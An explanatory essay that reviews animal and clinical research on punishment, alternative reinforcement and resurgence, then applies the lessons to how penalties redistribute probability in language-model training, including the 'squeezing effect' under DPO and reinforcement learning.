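Still, the experiments with rats and people both suggest that when learners can't tell which response is being punished, they find the situation unpleasant, may do less of everything, and keep making the response that causes the harm. Harsher punishment makes the situation more unpleasant without showing which response caused it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suspect that the delay and the imperfect link between click and ship made the game hard to learn. In the rat experiment they suspected the low rate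 of shocks, since a rat that pressed twenty times a minute would have been shocked for only one of those presses.

### Escape, aggression and resistance

Punished animals often escape if they can. In a 1965 experiment, subjects could leave a situation where responses were punished for one where they weren't. As the punishment became more intense, they made the punished response less and escaped more, according to the abstract reprinted on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour therapists. This supports Sidman's point about doctors and doubtful cases, because the easiest way to avoid punishment for doing something badly may be to stop doing it.

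But punishment doesn't always produce avoidance, because a shock can be strong enough to punish a response yet too weak to make a rat work to avoid it. *Negative Effects of Positive Reinforcement* (Perone, 2003) compares two experiments on rats. In one, rats reliably responded to postpone shocks only when the shocks were above about 1 milliampere. In the other, described above, shocks of 0.3 to 0.4 milliamperes stopped rats from pressing for food.

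Pain can also cause aggression. Roger Ulrich and Nathan Azrin showed in 1962 that two rats shocked in the same cage will often fight. But those shocks didn't depend on anything the rats did. Losing a reward can have a similar effect. Behaviorist Book Club describes an experiment in which nine teenagers earned coins by pulling a lever. When the coins stopped, seven punched a nearby target harder, and the punching declined when the coins returned. *A critical assessment of Murray Sidman's approach to coercion* (Rocha and Hunziker, 2021) also cites animal experiments in which aggression appeared under schedules of positive reinforcement.

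Resistance to the punisher is the hardest of the four to test in a laboratory, because a rat can't retaliate against the experimenter. Sidman's example was the public campaign to restrict shock therapy, which he saw as countercontrol against therapists. He may be right, but people who have never had shock therapy can also object to it because they think it is cruel. Rocha and Hunziker cite experiments in which cooperation improved when group members could punish those who didn't cooperate. Punishment didn't lead to the breakdown that Sidman's account would suggest, though the punished members may still have resented it.

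Clinical reports are mixed. Lerman and Vorndran reviewed laboratory and clinical research in *On the Status of Knowledge for Using Punishment* (2002). Some clients cried, became aggressive or tried to escape during treatment with punishment, while others improved in untargeted ways, such as playing more. Therapists usually combine punishment with rewards for better behaviour, so it is often unclear which part of a treatment caused a change. Lerman and Vorndran wanted more research on punishment, including how to make milder procedures work and how to phase them out.

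### Rewards have side effects too

Sidman recommended positive reinforcement as the alternative, but Perone replied that it has many of the same faults. In a 1961 experiment by Azrin, pigeons could peck one key for food or another to suspend the food schedule for a while. Although the schedule's only consequence was food, they often escaped from it, usually just after they had received food and had a long run of pecks ahead of them.

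A signal for food can act as a punisher when another signal means more frequent food. Jwaideh and Mulvaney (1976) gave pigeons food about every 30 seconds when a key was green and about every 120 seconds when it was red. They then hid the colours unless the bird pecked one of two side keys. The birds pecked less at a side key that could reveal either colour than at one that could reveal only green, so showing red reduced the pecking that produced it.

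Perone's students complained that he was punishing absence when attendance counted for 10% of their grade. After he switched to bonus points for attending, they complained that he was punishing them by withholding the bonus.

This makes the distinction between reward and punishment less clear than Sidman needed, but it proves less than Perone suggests. Rewarding people for doing something does mean withholding the reward when they don't, but that doesn't show that missing a bonus point has the same side effects as an electric shock. Perone's more worrying argument concerns delayed harm. Gambling and junk food reward people immediately and hurt them later, so people don't resist them, and may even object to attempts to ban the lottery. Sidman counted resistance as a drawback of punishment, but a harmful reward can last longer because nobody resists it. Perone concludes that we should judge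 a method by whether it leads to behaviour in the person's long-term interest.

### Which side effects stand?

Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, checked Sidman's claims against the available data. They called his concerns reasonable but found no strong evidence that the problems are "necessarily ubiquitous, long-lasting, or specific to punishment". They did not conclude that the problems never occur, a distinction that writers who defend punishment can miss. For example, *Contingent Electric Skin Shock* (2023), a defence of shock treatment for severe behaviour problems, cites Fontes and Shahan for the view that many arguments against punishment lack strong support.

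There is good evidence that punishment leads to escape when escape is possible, but pigeons also escape from food schedules. Punishment can also cause aggression, but so can the loss of a reward, so switching from punishment to extinction won't reliably prevent it. Countercontrol is plausible but poorly tested.

It is well established that shocks an animal can't control suppress its behaviour generally. When the shock depends on a response, suppression seems to spread most before the animal learns which response causes the shock. After that, it may give way to contrast, an increase in unpunished behaviour. Fear of a particular signal can last for years if the animal never encounters the signal without the shock.

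Sidman's simplest claim, that punishment doesn't teach a replacement behaviour, holds up best. The rats and students who learned to avoid punishment had a better alternative only because the experimenters had already taught them a second response and kept rewarding it.

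## What changes when an alternative response is rewarded?

Most animals in the early punishment experiments could avoid a shock only by giving up food. In 1963, William Holz, Nathan Azrin and Teodoro Ayllon studied patients in a mental hospital who made a simple response to earn a reward. They punished the response mildly, by following it with a short period in which responding earned nothing. This had little effect while the patients had no other way to earn the reward. When a second response earned the same reward without punishment, the patients completely stopped making the punished one.

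Herman and Azrin found much the same in 1964 with a loud noise as the punisher. When patients had only one response available, they kept making it despite the noise, though less often. They switched when another response earned the same reinforcer without the noise.

The punisher was equally mild in both conditions, but a patient with only one response could avoid it only by giving up all reward. A patient with a second rewarded response could switch to it without losing any reward, so even a slight annoyance was reason enough to switch.

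The alternative can be simple. Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of reinforcement for alternative behavior during punishment of self-injury*, worked with four adults with intellectual disabilities who hit or bit themselves. A brief reprimand or light restraint after each self-injury worked better when staff also gave the adults leisure items and praised them for handling the items.

### Cocaine or sugar

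The second reward can also differ from the first. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014) trained rats to earn cocaine in two steps. A rat pressed a "seeking" lever for an unpredictable time, about two minutes on average, until a "taking" lever appeared. One press on that lever delivered the drug. Later, on a random half of these cycles, either seeking or taking led to a foot shock instead of cocaine. Some rats could also earn sugar solution at any point by poking their noses into a tray.

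When cocaine was the only reward, shocks for taking suppressed the behaviour less than shocks for seeking did. When sugar was also available, the two punishments were equally effective. Rats that had responded almost entirely for cocaine at the taking step responded mostly for sugar when taking cocaine brought shocks.

In another experiment, Pelloux and colleagues gave rats access to cocaine for either one or six hours a day before punishing them for seeking it. The six-hour rats took more and more of the drug. When no sugar was available, punishment later suppressed seeking less in the six-hour rats than in the one-hour rats, but when sugar was available, the two groups sought cocaine at similar rates on average under punishment.

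Even with sugar available, a minority of rats still made more than 100 seeking responses per session near the end of the punishment phase. These rats were more common after six-hour access, and sugar did not make them less common. They earned sugar about as readily as the other rats did, so they had not simply overlooked it.

### Replacing a behaviour, step by step

Therapists also reward alternative responses, in a method called differential reinforcement of alternative behaviour (DRA). Much of the research concerns people with autism or intellectual disabilities who injure themselves or attack others. In functional communication training, a widely used version of DRA, the alternative is a way of asking for something.

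Suppose a boy hits his teacher during lessons. The therapist first has to find out what reinforces the hitting, using a procedure called a functional analysis. *Assessment and Treatment of Target Behavior Maintained by Social Avoidance* (Slocum, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) describes sessions of five or ten minutes that each test one possible reinforcer. In some sessions, the therapist gives the boy schoolwork and lets him stop for 30 seconds whenever he hits. In others, the therapist takes away a favourite toy and returns it for 30 seconds after each hit, or gives him attention only when he hits. In a comparison condition, he has toys and attention but no work. If he hits much more during schoolwork than in the comparison condition, breaks from work are probably reinforcing the hitting.

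The therapist then chooses an easier and safer way for him to get a break, such as handing over a card. At first the therapist prompts him to use the card and gives him a break every time he does. If he hits, he no longer gets a break and the lesson continues, which is the extinction part of the treatment.

The alternative should bring the same reward that the unwanted behaviour did. Slocum and colleagues describe an earlier study of four people whose aggression or self-injury got them out of social contact. Therapists rewarded them with food for interacting appropriately, but an outburst still ended the contact. This didn't work well enough, even after the therapists introduced social contact more gradually. Treatment succeeded only when appropriate interaction also earned a break and outbursts no longer did. Those two changes were made together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed,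 though it makes sense that food would be a poor substitute for being left alone.

A boy who gets a break whenever he asks may never finish his schoolwork, so the last step is to make reinforcement less frequent, or "thin" it. The therapist might signal one minute in which the card earns a break, followed by one minute in which it doesn't, and later extend the second period to four minutes. *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning with the Terminal Schedule Probe Method* (Strohmeier, Thuman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to thin: moving in small steps, jumping straight to the final schedule, or trying the final schedule briefly and using the result to choose the next step.

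The therapist could instead reward the boy for every five minutes without hitting. Savage (2024), in *Differential Reinforcement*, a guide for people who work with autistic children, distinguishes this from reinforcing a useful or incompatible behaviour. Rewarding the absence of hitting doesn't specify what the boy should do instead, but he will be doing something when the reward arrives. Behaviorist Book Club's *Differential Reinforcement* guide cites an experiment with three undergraduates in which rewarding the absence of one response increased other responses that the researchers hadn't chosen to reinforce. This accidental reinforcement explained much of the drop in the original response. The therapist may therefore be training a replacement for hitting without knowing what it is.

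### Is the alternative enough?

Rewarding an alternative response is often not enough on its own. In *Functional Communication Training With and Without Extinction and Punishment*, Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1993) treated four hospital inpatients with severe intellectual disabilities and destructive behaviour. For some of them, communication training alone did not reduce the behaviour enough to matter clinically. Combining the training with punishment gave the largest and most consistent reductions.

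Hagopian, Fisher and colleagues (1998), in *Effectiveness of Functional Communication Training With and Without Extinction and Punishment*, extended the comparison to 21 inpatients. They defined success as a 90% reduction in problem behaviour. In 11 cases, therapists first tried the training without extinction, so problem behaviour still produced the same consequence as the new request. The figures for those 11 cases come from MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall (2024), in *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction*.

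| Communication training with | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither extinction nor punishment | No case reached a 90% reduction, and problem behaviour rose by 17.4% on average |
| Extinction | Nearly half of the applications reached a 90% reduction |
| Extinction, followed by delays or more demands | The treatment became less effective in about half of the applications |
| Punishment, with or without delays or demands | Every case reached a 90% reduction |

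These groups are not matched. Therapists probably turned to punishment when milder treatment had failed, which would make those cases harder than average, but those clients had also had more training by then. Even so, the perfect record in the last row is hard to dismiss, and it counts against the view that a good alternative makes punishment unnecessary.

Hagopian and colleagues added punishment to a rewarded alternative, communication training, and results improved. They didn't use these cases to test punishment without the training, so we can't tell from the figures how much it would have achieved alone. With the hospital patients in 1963 and the four adults who injured themselves, researchers instead kept the punisher the same and added an alternative, which also improved results.

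Later therapists had better results with extinction. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules during functional communication training* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) summarizes 25 consecutive applications in which communication training with extinction reduced destructive behaviour by 92% on average. In 88% of the applications, therapists reached their final, thinner schedule while destructive behaviour stayed low. They needed extra procedures in 28%. Because the 92% is an average, some clients may have improved by less than 90%, so it can't be compared directly with the 1998 results.

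One possible reason for the improvement is that therapists got better at thinning. Rooker and colleagues (2013) analysed 58 applications of the treatment in *Functional communication training with and without alternative reinforcement and punishment*. Their results suggest that it works better if clients have additional sources of reinforcement and if therapists alternate periods when requests do and don't work. The researchers acknowledged that their cases were difficult to compare with the earlier ones.

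### Paying more for the alternative

Extinction is sometimes impractical or dangerous. A carer can't ignore a teenager who is hitting his head against a wall, but stepping in may give him the attention that reinforces the hitting. Extinction can also temporarily make the problem worse. According to Briggs and colleagues, earlier reviews found bursts of self-injury in 43% of cases in which therapists used extinction alone, and aggression in 29%. Combining extinction with other procedures, such as DRA, more than halved the number of cases with these side effects.

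Behaviour analysts used to disagree about whether treatment without extinction counts as DRA. Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *On the definition of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior*, argue that it does, provided the alternative is reinforced more than the unwanted behaviour.

In the 11 unsuccessful cases in the table, hitting and asking brought the same reward, so the clients had no particular reason to switch. This doesn't explain why their behaviour got worse, however.

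In *An investigation of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior without extinction*, Athens and Vollmer (2010) studied seven children with developmental disabilities. Problem behaviour still brought a reinforcer, but appropriate behaviour brought a longer, better or quicker one. The children's behaviour often responded to these differences, and it generally improved most when the researchers changed all three together.

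MacNaul and colleagues treated four autistic children at home in this way. One was a two-year-old who misbehaved to get things he wanted. In one arrangement, he got the item immediately if he asked and after 40 seconds if he misbehaved, and kept it for ten seconds either way. In the other, he waited 40 seconds either way, but got the item for 35 seconds if he asked and ten if he misbehaved. Both arrangements reduced problem behaviour and increased requests in all four children. The researchers recruited the families through community flyers, so the children's problems may have been milder than those of the hospital inpatients.

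*A review of empirical support for differential reinforcement of alternative behavior* (Petscher, Rey and Bailey, 2009) covered studies from 1980 to 2008 and found good support for using DRA to treat destructive behaviour and food refusal, including in some studies without extinction. MacNaul and Neely (2018), in *Systematic Review of Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior Without Extinction*, looked at studies of autistic people and found that the method worked for most participants.

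These reviews may be too optimistic, because they can include only what researchers chose to publish. Hagopian and colleagues complained that studies of communication training usually had few participants and mostly reported successful cases. Case series that include every client, such as theirs, are a better guide to how often the treatment fails.

### The old behaviour returns

Even a successful replacement can be temporary. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, define resurgence as an increase in a suppressed behaviour after conditions worsen for a more recently reinforced alternative. In the standard experiment, a rat first earns food by pressing one lever. That lever then stops producing food while another response starts producing it, and the rat switches. When the new response also stops producing food, the rat often goes back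 to the first lever, although it still produces none.

In *An Evaluation of Resurgence During Functional Communication Training*, Wacker, Harding and colleagues studied three children who had learned to request short play breaks. The researchers occasionally ran sessions in which requests earned nothing, and destructive behaviour returned in all three children.

Thinning is a milder version of the same problem, because the alternative is still rewarded, but less. Briggs and colleagues reviewed the records of their 25 applications, with 20 people aged 2 to 19. They found resurgence at least once in 19 of the 25 applications (76%), and after 47 of the 111 reductions in reinforcement (42%). It occurred in all eight applications in which the person had used the destructive behaviour to escape something.

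The 42% alone, however, is weak evidence that thinning causes resurgence, because the criterion was easy to meet. Briggs and colleagues counted a reduction as producing resurgence if the highest rate in the next three sessions exceeded the highest rate in the previous five. If thinning made no difference and the rates in these eight sessions varied at random, the highest rate would still fall among the last three sessions 3/8 of the time, or 37.5%, assuming no ties. Ties lower this figure and are common when many sessions have no destructive behaviour, so chance probably explains less than 37.5%.

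The size of the increases is more worrying. In the steps that met the criterion, the highest rate rose on average from 13% of the pre-treatment level to 66%, and in some cases it exceeded the pre-treatment level. This average overstates the typical effect because it leaves out every step without an increase. But a fivefold rise in self-injury or aggression matters to a family even if it follows only a minority of steps.

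Punishing the old behaviour during treatment doesn't reliably prevent its return, which is called resurgence. *Efeitos da punição de uma resposta alternativa na ressurgência de uma resposta* (Azevedo, 2018), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Brasília, reviews experiments in which researchers punished the original response while reinforcing another. Resurgence generally occurred anyway, with one exception. It tended to be greater when the original response had received more training, or larger and more frequent rewards.

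### Why does it return?

Some researchers explain resurgence as a choice between two responses whose relative value has changed. The account, called Resurgence as Choice, builds on the matching law. In a simplified form, where *V* is the value of a response, it is:

$$\text{share of responses that are the old one} = \frac{V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}+V_{\text{alt}}}$$

In this account, a response's value depends on how much reinforcement it has produced, with recent experience counting for more. The old response keeps a little value after extinction because its earlier reinforcement never stops counting entirely.

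Suppose the old response has a value of 1 and the alternative a value of 19. The old response makes up 1/20 of the total, or 5%. If rewarding the alternative less often reduces its value to 4, the old response's share rises to 1/5, or 20%, even though its value is still 1.

The old response can make up a larger share of all responses even as its rate falls. If a rat makes 20 responses a minute and 5% of them are the old response, it makes the old response once a minute. If that share rises to 20% but the rat slows to four responses a minute, the rate of the old response falls to 0.8 a minute. The full account therefore also includes a term for the animal's overall response rate, which falls as the available rewards get worse.

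Another explanation is behavioural momentum theory, which holds that reinforcers delivered in a situation make behaviour learned there more persistent, even if a different response earned them. *Relative effects of four resurgence-mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* points out that, on this theory, generously reinforcing an alternative suppresses the unwanted behaviour now but makes it more likely to return when the reinforcement stops. The study also found less resurgence when the unwanted behaviour had originally earned reinforcers less often. The choice account also predicts this, since the old response would have less value left, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

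In a third account, Mark Bouton treats resurgence as a kind of renewal, like the return of punished lever-pressing when a rat leaves the chamber where it was shocked. The animal learns not to make the old response while the alternative is being rewarded. When the rewards stop, the animal is effectively in a different situation, where what it learned no longer applies.

### Punishing the replacement

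If resurgence happens because the alternative has become worse, punishing the alternative should produce it even if the food continues. Fontes, Todorov and Shahan (2018) tested this in *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence of a previously extinguished target behavior*. Rats learned a response for food, and then that response stopped producing food while an alternative produced it instead. In the last phase, the alternative still produced food but also began to produce foot shocks, which grew stronger across sessions. The rats went back to the old response, even though it still produced no food.

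The first time the rats went through this sequence, the old response returned mostly at the stronger shock levels. This result is hard to fit to Bouton's account, because the first shock already changes the situation, so one might expect the old response to return then, whatever the strength of the shock. The choice account fits better, because a stronger shock reduces the value of the alternative further. However, when the researchers repeated the whole sequence twice with the same rats, the old response tended to return at the weakest level.

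Azevedo, who also publishes as Fontes, describes this experiment and two others in the dissertation.

| Punisher for the alternative response | Rats that returned to the old response |
|---|---|
| Shock of 0.6 milliamperes from the start | 3 of 6 |
| Shock rising from 0.25 to 0.75 milliamperes | 6 of 6, in each of three runs |
| Time-out rising from 5 to 50 seconds | 1 of 6 |

Unfamiliar shocks often reduce all behavior, so starting with a strong shock may have hidden a change in some rats' balance between the two responses. The time-outs may have been too mild to make the alternative much less attractive. Both explanations are guesses, and with six rats in each experiment, the difference between three and six could partly be luck. Rats that avoid shocks by responding less may also collect less food, so lost food could account for some of the resurgence in the first two rows.

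For a therapist, the risk is that someone will disapprove of the new behaviour. If a child learns to ask for a break and his teacher then scolds him for asking too often, he is in a similar position to these rats.

Teaching several alternatives hasn't reliably prevented resurgence. In *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior* (2025), most participants showed resurgence even after learning more than one acceptable response. A more promising method is to interrupt rewards for the alternative during treatment. Shahan and colleagues report that rats show less resurgence after sessions in which the alternative is rewarded have alternated with equally long sessions in which it isn't. The rats may learn that the old lever is no more likely to produce a reward when the new one has stopped doing so.

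## Where does probability go when an output is penalised?

The animals that gave up a punished response most readily had a second response that was already being reinforced. A language model always has other outputs that can gain the probability a penalty removes, but the penalty doesn't specify how to divide it among them. The division depends on the probabilities the model assigned beforehand, including how rare the penalised output already was, and sometimes the correct answer ends up less likely than before.

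### How much information is in "wrong"?

In information theory, a message with probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits. Suppose a learner guesses at random among *n* possible answers, one of which is correct. The feedback "right" has probability 1/*n*, so it carries log₂(*n*) bits. The feedback "wrong" has probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it carries log₂(*n*/(*n* − 1)) bits.

| Equally likely answers | "Right" | "Wrong" |
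|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 50,000 | 15.6 bits | 0.00003 bits |

Many language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. A model with exactly 50,000 would need 49,999 different tokens marked wrong to learn as much as it would from one token marked right.

The asymmetry in the table mostly concerns learners who are guessing, whereas a trained model has strong expectations. If an answer had a 60% chance of being correct, "right" provides only 0.74 bits of information and "wrong" provides 1.32. Correcting a confident mistake can therefore provide more information than confirming a confident success.

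These figures also describe an ideal learner, which sets a wrong answer's probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. Training by small updates redistributes probability differently.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a model gives four answers, A, B, C and D, probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and B is correct. The log-likelihood of an answer *y* is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total:

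$$\ln p_y = z_y - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Raising *y*'s own logit slightly changes this at a rate of 1 − *p*<sub>y</sub>. Raising another logit *j* increases the total, so it changes ln *p*<sub>y</sub> at a rate of −*p*<sub>j</sub>. A penalty moves every logit in the direction that lowers ln *p*<sub>y</sub>, by an amount proportional to these rates. With a step size of *s*:

$$\Delta z_y = -s(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +s\,p_j$$

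Reinforcing *y* reverses both signs. The table shows one update with *s* = 1, which is far larger than a real training step but makes the changes easy to see.

| Update | A | B (correct) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Penalise A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Penalise D | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Reinforce B | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Penalising A works well here. Every other answer gains, and B gains most because it already had the highest probability among them. D is also wrong, but penalising it lowers B from 0.25 to 0.21. D loses only 4 percentage points, while A, another wrong answer, gains 11. An ideal learner that ruled out D would have raised B to 0.26.

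A gains probability and B loses it because the penalty on D raises the other logits unequally. A's logit rises by 0.60, which multiplies its softmax weight by 1.82, while B's rises by 0.25, which multiplies its weight by only 1.28. The sum of the softmax weights grows by a factor of 1.54, and an answer gains probability only if its weight grows by more than that.

If training lowered D's logit by the same 0.95 without those upward pushes on the other logits, A, B and C would each gain about 3% of their previous probability. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, contains an attempted proof that other outputs lose probability when only the penalised logit changes. The proof has a sign error, and its own formula shows the other outputs gaining probability.

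The calculation also assumes that training can set each logit directly. A real update changes weights that many outputs and prompts share, which can do further damage.

### The squeezing effect

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive a rule for which outputs gain. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as those from a program that checks answers.) For a small penalty on *y*, the change in any other output *i* is approximately:

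$$\Delta p_i \approx s\,p_i\,(p_y + p_i - C), \qquad C = \sum_j p_j^2$$

*C* is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same, which is 0.435 in the example. An unpenalised output gains probability if its own probability plus that of the penalised output is more than *C*. When training penalises D, A gains because 0.05 + 0.60 is more than 0.435, and B loses because 0.05 + 0.25 is less. When training penalises A, every other output gains because A's probability of 0.60 is already more than *C*.

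When a model is confident, *C* is high. If one token has a probability of 0.9, *C* is at least 0.81, and penalising a very unlikely token will lower the probability of every other token except the most likely one.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved that in a simple softmax classifier with fixed inputs to its last layer, penalising an output always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of whichever other output was most likely. The remaining outputs tend to lose more probability when the model is more confident and when the penalised output is less likely, but this is not guaranteed.

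Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a classifier that had 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, the probability taken from the penalised class spread evenly over the others. They then used a model that was fairly confident in classes 5 to 11. Penalising class 11, the most likely class, moved probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

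Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives an intuitive explanation. The probability of an output is its own weight divided by the total weight of all outputs, so training can lower it by reducing the numerator or increasing the denominator. Each weight is the exponential of a logit, and the exponential function is steepest where the logit is highest. For a given change in logit, raising the logit of the most likely output therefore increases the denominator the most.

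The effect grows with repeated penalties. In the four-answer example, three penalties on D raise A to 0.90 and leave B at 0.08. D started at only 0.05, so nearly all of A's gain came from B and C.

Even a penalty that starts well can turn into squeezing if it continues. Suppose C were the correct answer and training penalised A four times in a row:

| Penalties on A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
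| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

C gains probability at first, but by the third penalty A is rare and B has become the most likely answer. From then on, C loses probability to B. Someone who sampled fresh answers after each update would mostly see B by this point and start penalising it instead, while someone working from a fixed list would keep penalising A.

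### Evidence from preference training

The best measurements come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. It widens the gap between their log-likelihoods relative to a frozen copy of the model. Each update pushes up the preferred answer, so DPO isn't penalty-only training, but it also penalises the rejected answer's log-likelihood. In the common off-policy version, the rejected answer may be one that the model would almost never write.

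Researchers had already noticed that long DPO training makes even preferred answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland wanted to know where the probability went. They trained six models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability of answers the models had not trained on, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers, replies to unrelated questions and random strings of words.

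Nearly everything they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers. To find where the probability went, they fed the model the preferred answer one token at a time, recorded the probability of the most likely next token at each position, and added up the logarithms of these probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, ordinary training on the preferred answers had raised the log-likelihood of those answers from −130 to −90.

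Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't necessarily produce a good answer, or even a grammatical one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why some models repeat themselves after preference training. In one of their examples, the model thanks the user again and again.

The theory fits well, but a puzzle remains because training also pushes the preferred answer up. If the two pushes are equally strong and follow the same preceding text, their effects on all the other logits cancel exactly. In the four-answer example, reinforcing B while penalising D with *s* = 1 gives probabilities of 0.43, 0.49, 0.07 and 0.01, so the probability of B, the correct answer, nearly doubles.

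Ren replies that two answers rarely share their preceding text for long. Once they diverge, the model is predicting the next word of two different passages, so the pushes no longer cancel. Each preferred answer is also pushed up directly only once per pass through the data, while the penalties on thousands of other rejected answers may each affect it slightly.

Ren tested whether squeezing still happens with pairing by building a tiny model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens that predicted each token from the one before. Training it on random sequences made its predictions flatter. When Ren added an equal number of random sequences to penalise, the predictions became more peaked, which is evidence that pairing doesn't prevent concentration. Ren summarises the difference as "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". The flatter predictions don't show that positive gradients scatter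 probability in general, because any model that learns to imitate uniformly random tokens will end up with flat predictions.

A better test is to change how rare the rejected answers are. Ren and Sutherland first trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones more likely, and then ran DPO as usual. Other answers lost probability more slowly than with the standard method. They asked two AI judges to compare the two methods' results on 1,000 test questions.

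| Passes of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected answers, and better afterwards. The judges disagree about how much it improved, and Claude's preference after two passes is close to an even split.

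In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tried the same remedy on Pythia-410M, one of the small models in Ren and Sutherland's study, and found that it helped much less. They also tested a more direct remedy, a "gate" that weakens the penalty when the rejected answer is already unlikely. The table gives average changes in log-likelihood compared with the model before DPO.

| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
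|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Training on both answers first | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO with a gate | +1.2 to +1.3 | −1.4 to −3.9 |

A fall of 11.9 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, but in an answer 100 tokens long, the average token would lose only about 11% of its probability. Under standard DPO, the most likely tokens meanwhile gained 5.9, the same pattern Ren and Sutherland found.

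Training on both answers first protected the unrelated answers somewhat, but the gate protected them much better. This fits the idea that penalties on rare outputs cause most of the harm, but Mouiche and Bahi point out that the gate has a second effect. DPO's updates weaken as the gap between the two answers widens. A gated penalty widens the gap more slowly, so the preferred answer gets a strong upward push for longer. Some of the improvement may come from that extra reinforcement.

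Two other methods, IPO and Cal-DPO, avoided most of the damage without accounting for rarity. Preferred answers lost only about 1 log unit of probability under IPO and gained about 1 under Cal-DPO, which trains toward a fixed target instead of an ever wider gap. Rarity is therefore not the only thing worth controlling, and it may be enough to stop widening the gap once the model prefers the right answer by a reasonable amount.

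A similar problem occurs in models that handle images as well as text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The paper argues that DPO's built-in weakening of updates from these answers often isn't enough, so the updates are still too large.

### Penalising *p* or log *p*

So far, every penalty has lowered the logarithm of a probability. A loss can instead lower the probability itself, which multiplies every push by *p*<sub>y</sub>:

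$$\Delta z_y = -s\,p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +s\,p_y\,p_j$$

Penalising an output's probability instead of its logarithm shifts probability in the same direction, but the update is small when the output is rare. Penalising D's probability with *s* = 1 moves B from 0.250 to 0.248, compared with 0.21 when the penalty applies to the logarithm. Penalising A's probability still lowers it usefully, giving 0.51, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.06 for A, B, C and D. For a token with a probability of 0.00001, the gradient is 100,000 times larger when the penalty applies to the logarithm.

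Lowering an output's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces its log-likelihood as much as lowering it from 100% to 0.1%. A loss on log *p* therefore keeps pushing an output down however rare it already is. A loss on *p* pushes less as the output gets rarer, and so does the unlikelihood loss that Welleck and colleagues used against repetition, so these losses can hardly reduce a rare output further, even if it is dangerous.

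Papers sometimes confuse the two. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) explains squeezing with the formula for penalising *p*, in which the push on each alternative is proportional to the probability of the error times the probability of that alternative. The formula correctly predicts that more likely alternatives get larger pushes, but it also predicts almost no movement when the error is rare, which is where Ren and Sutherland found the worst squeezing.

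Sampling from the current model has a similar protective effect on average. If training penalises log *p* only for answers the model has just produced, D receives a full-strength push but appears only one time in twenty. The average push is therefore the same as for a loss on *p*, which Zhu and colleagues analyse to explain why training on wrong answers alone worked. The protection is incomplete because a long answer contains many tokens, a few of them rare, and a rare token in a wrong answer is penalised at full strength.

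### Does squeezing happen in reinforcement learning?

Huo and colleagues argue that it does, and that this explains why reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt more than its best of many. They trained two models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same problem. Three sizes of training set and five sets of competition problems gave fifteen comparisons for each model. Pass@128 fell in eleven of the fifteen for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and rose in all fifteen for the model with 7 billion.

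They suggest that smaller models suffer more from squeezing because those models start out more sharply peaked. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how peaked the models were at the start. They did measure the log-likelihood of the answer each model produces by always choosing the most probable token. On one set of problems, GRPO raised this from −124.3 to −122.4, a small change for a whole answer. On a second set it rose from −120.7 to −115.0, but the same figure appears to seven decimal places for three different training methods, which looks like a copying error.

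GRPO also reinforces correct answers, which can concentrate probability even without penalties. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy dropped after training only on correct answers but stayed close to its starting level after training only on wrong ones. Huo and colleagues' results may therefore be due more to reinforcement than to squeezing.

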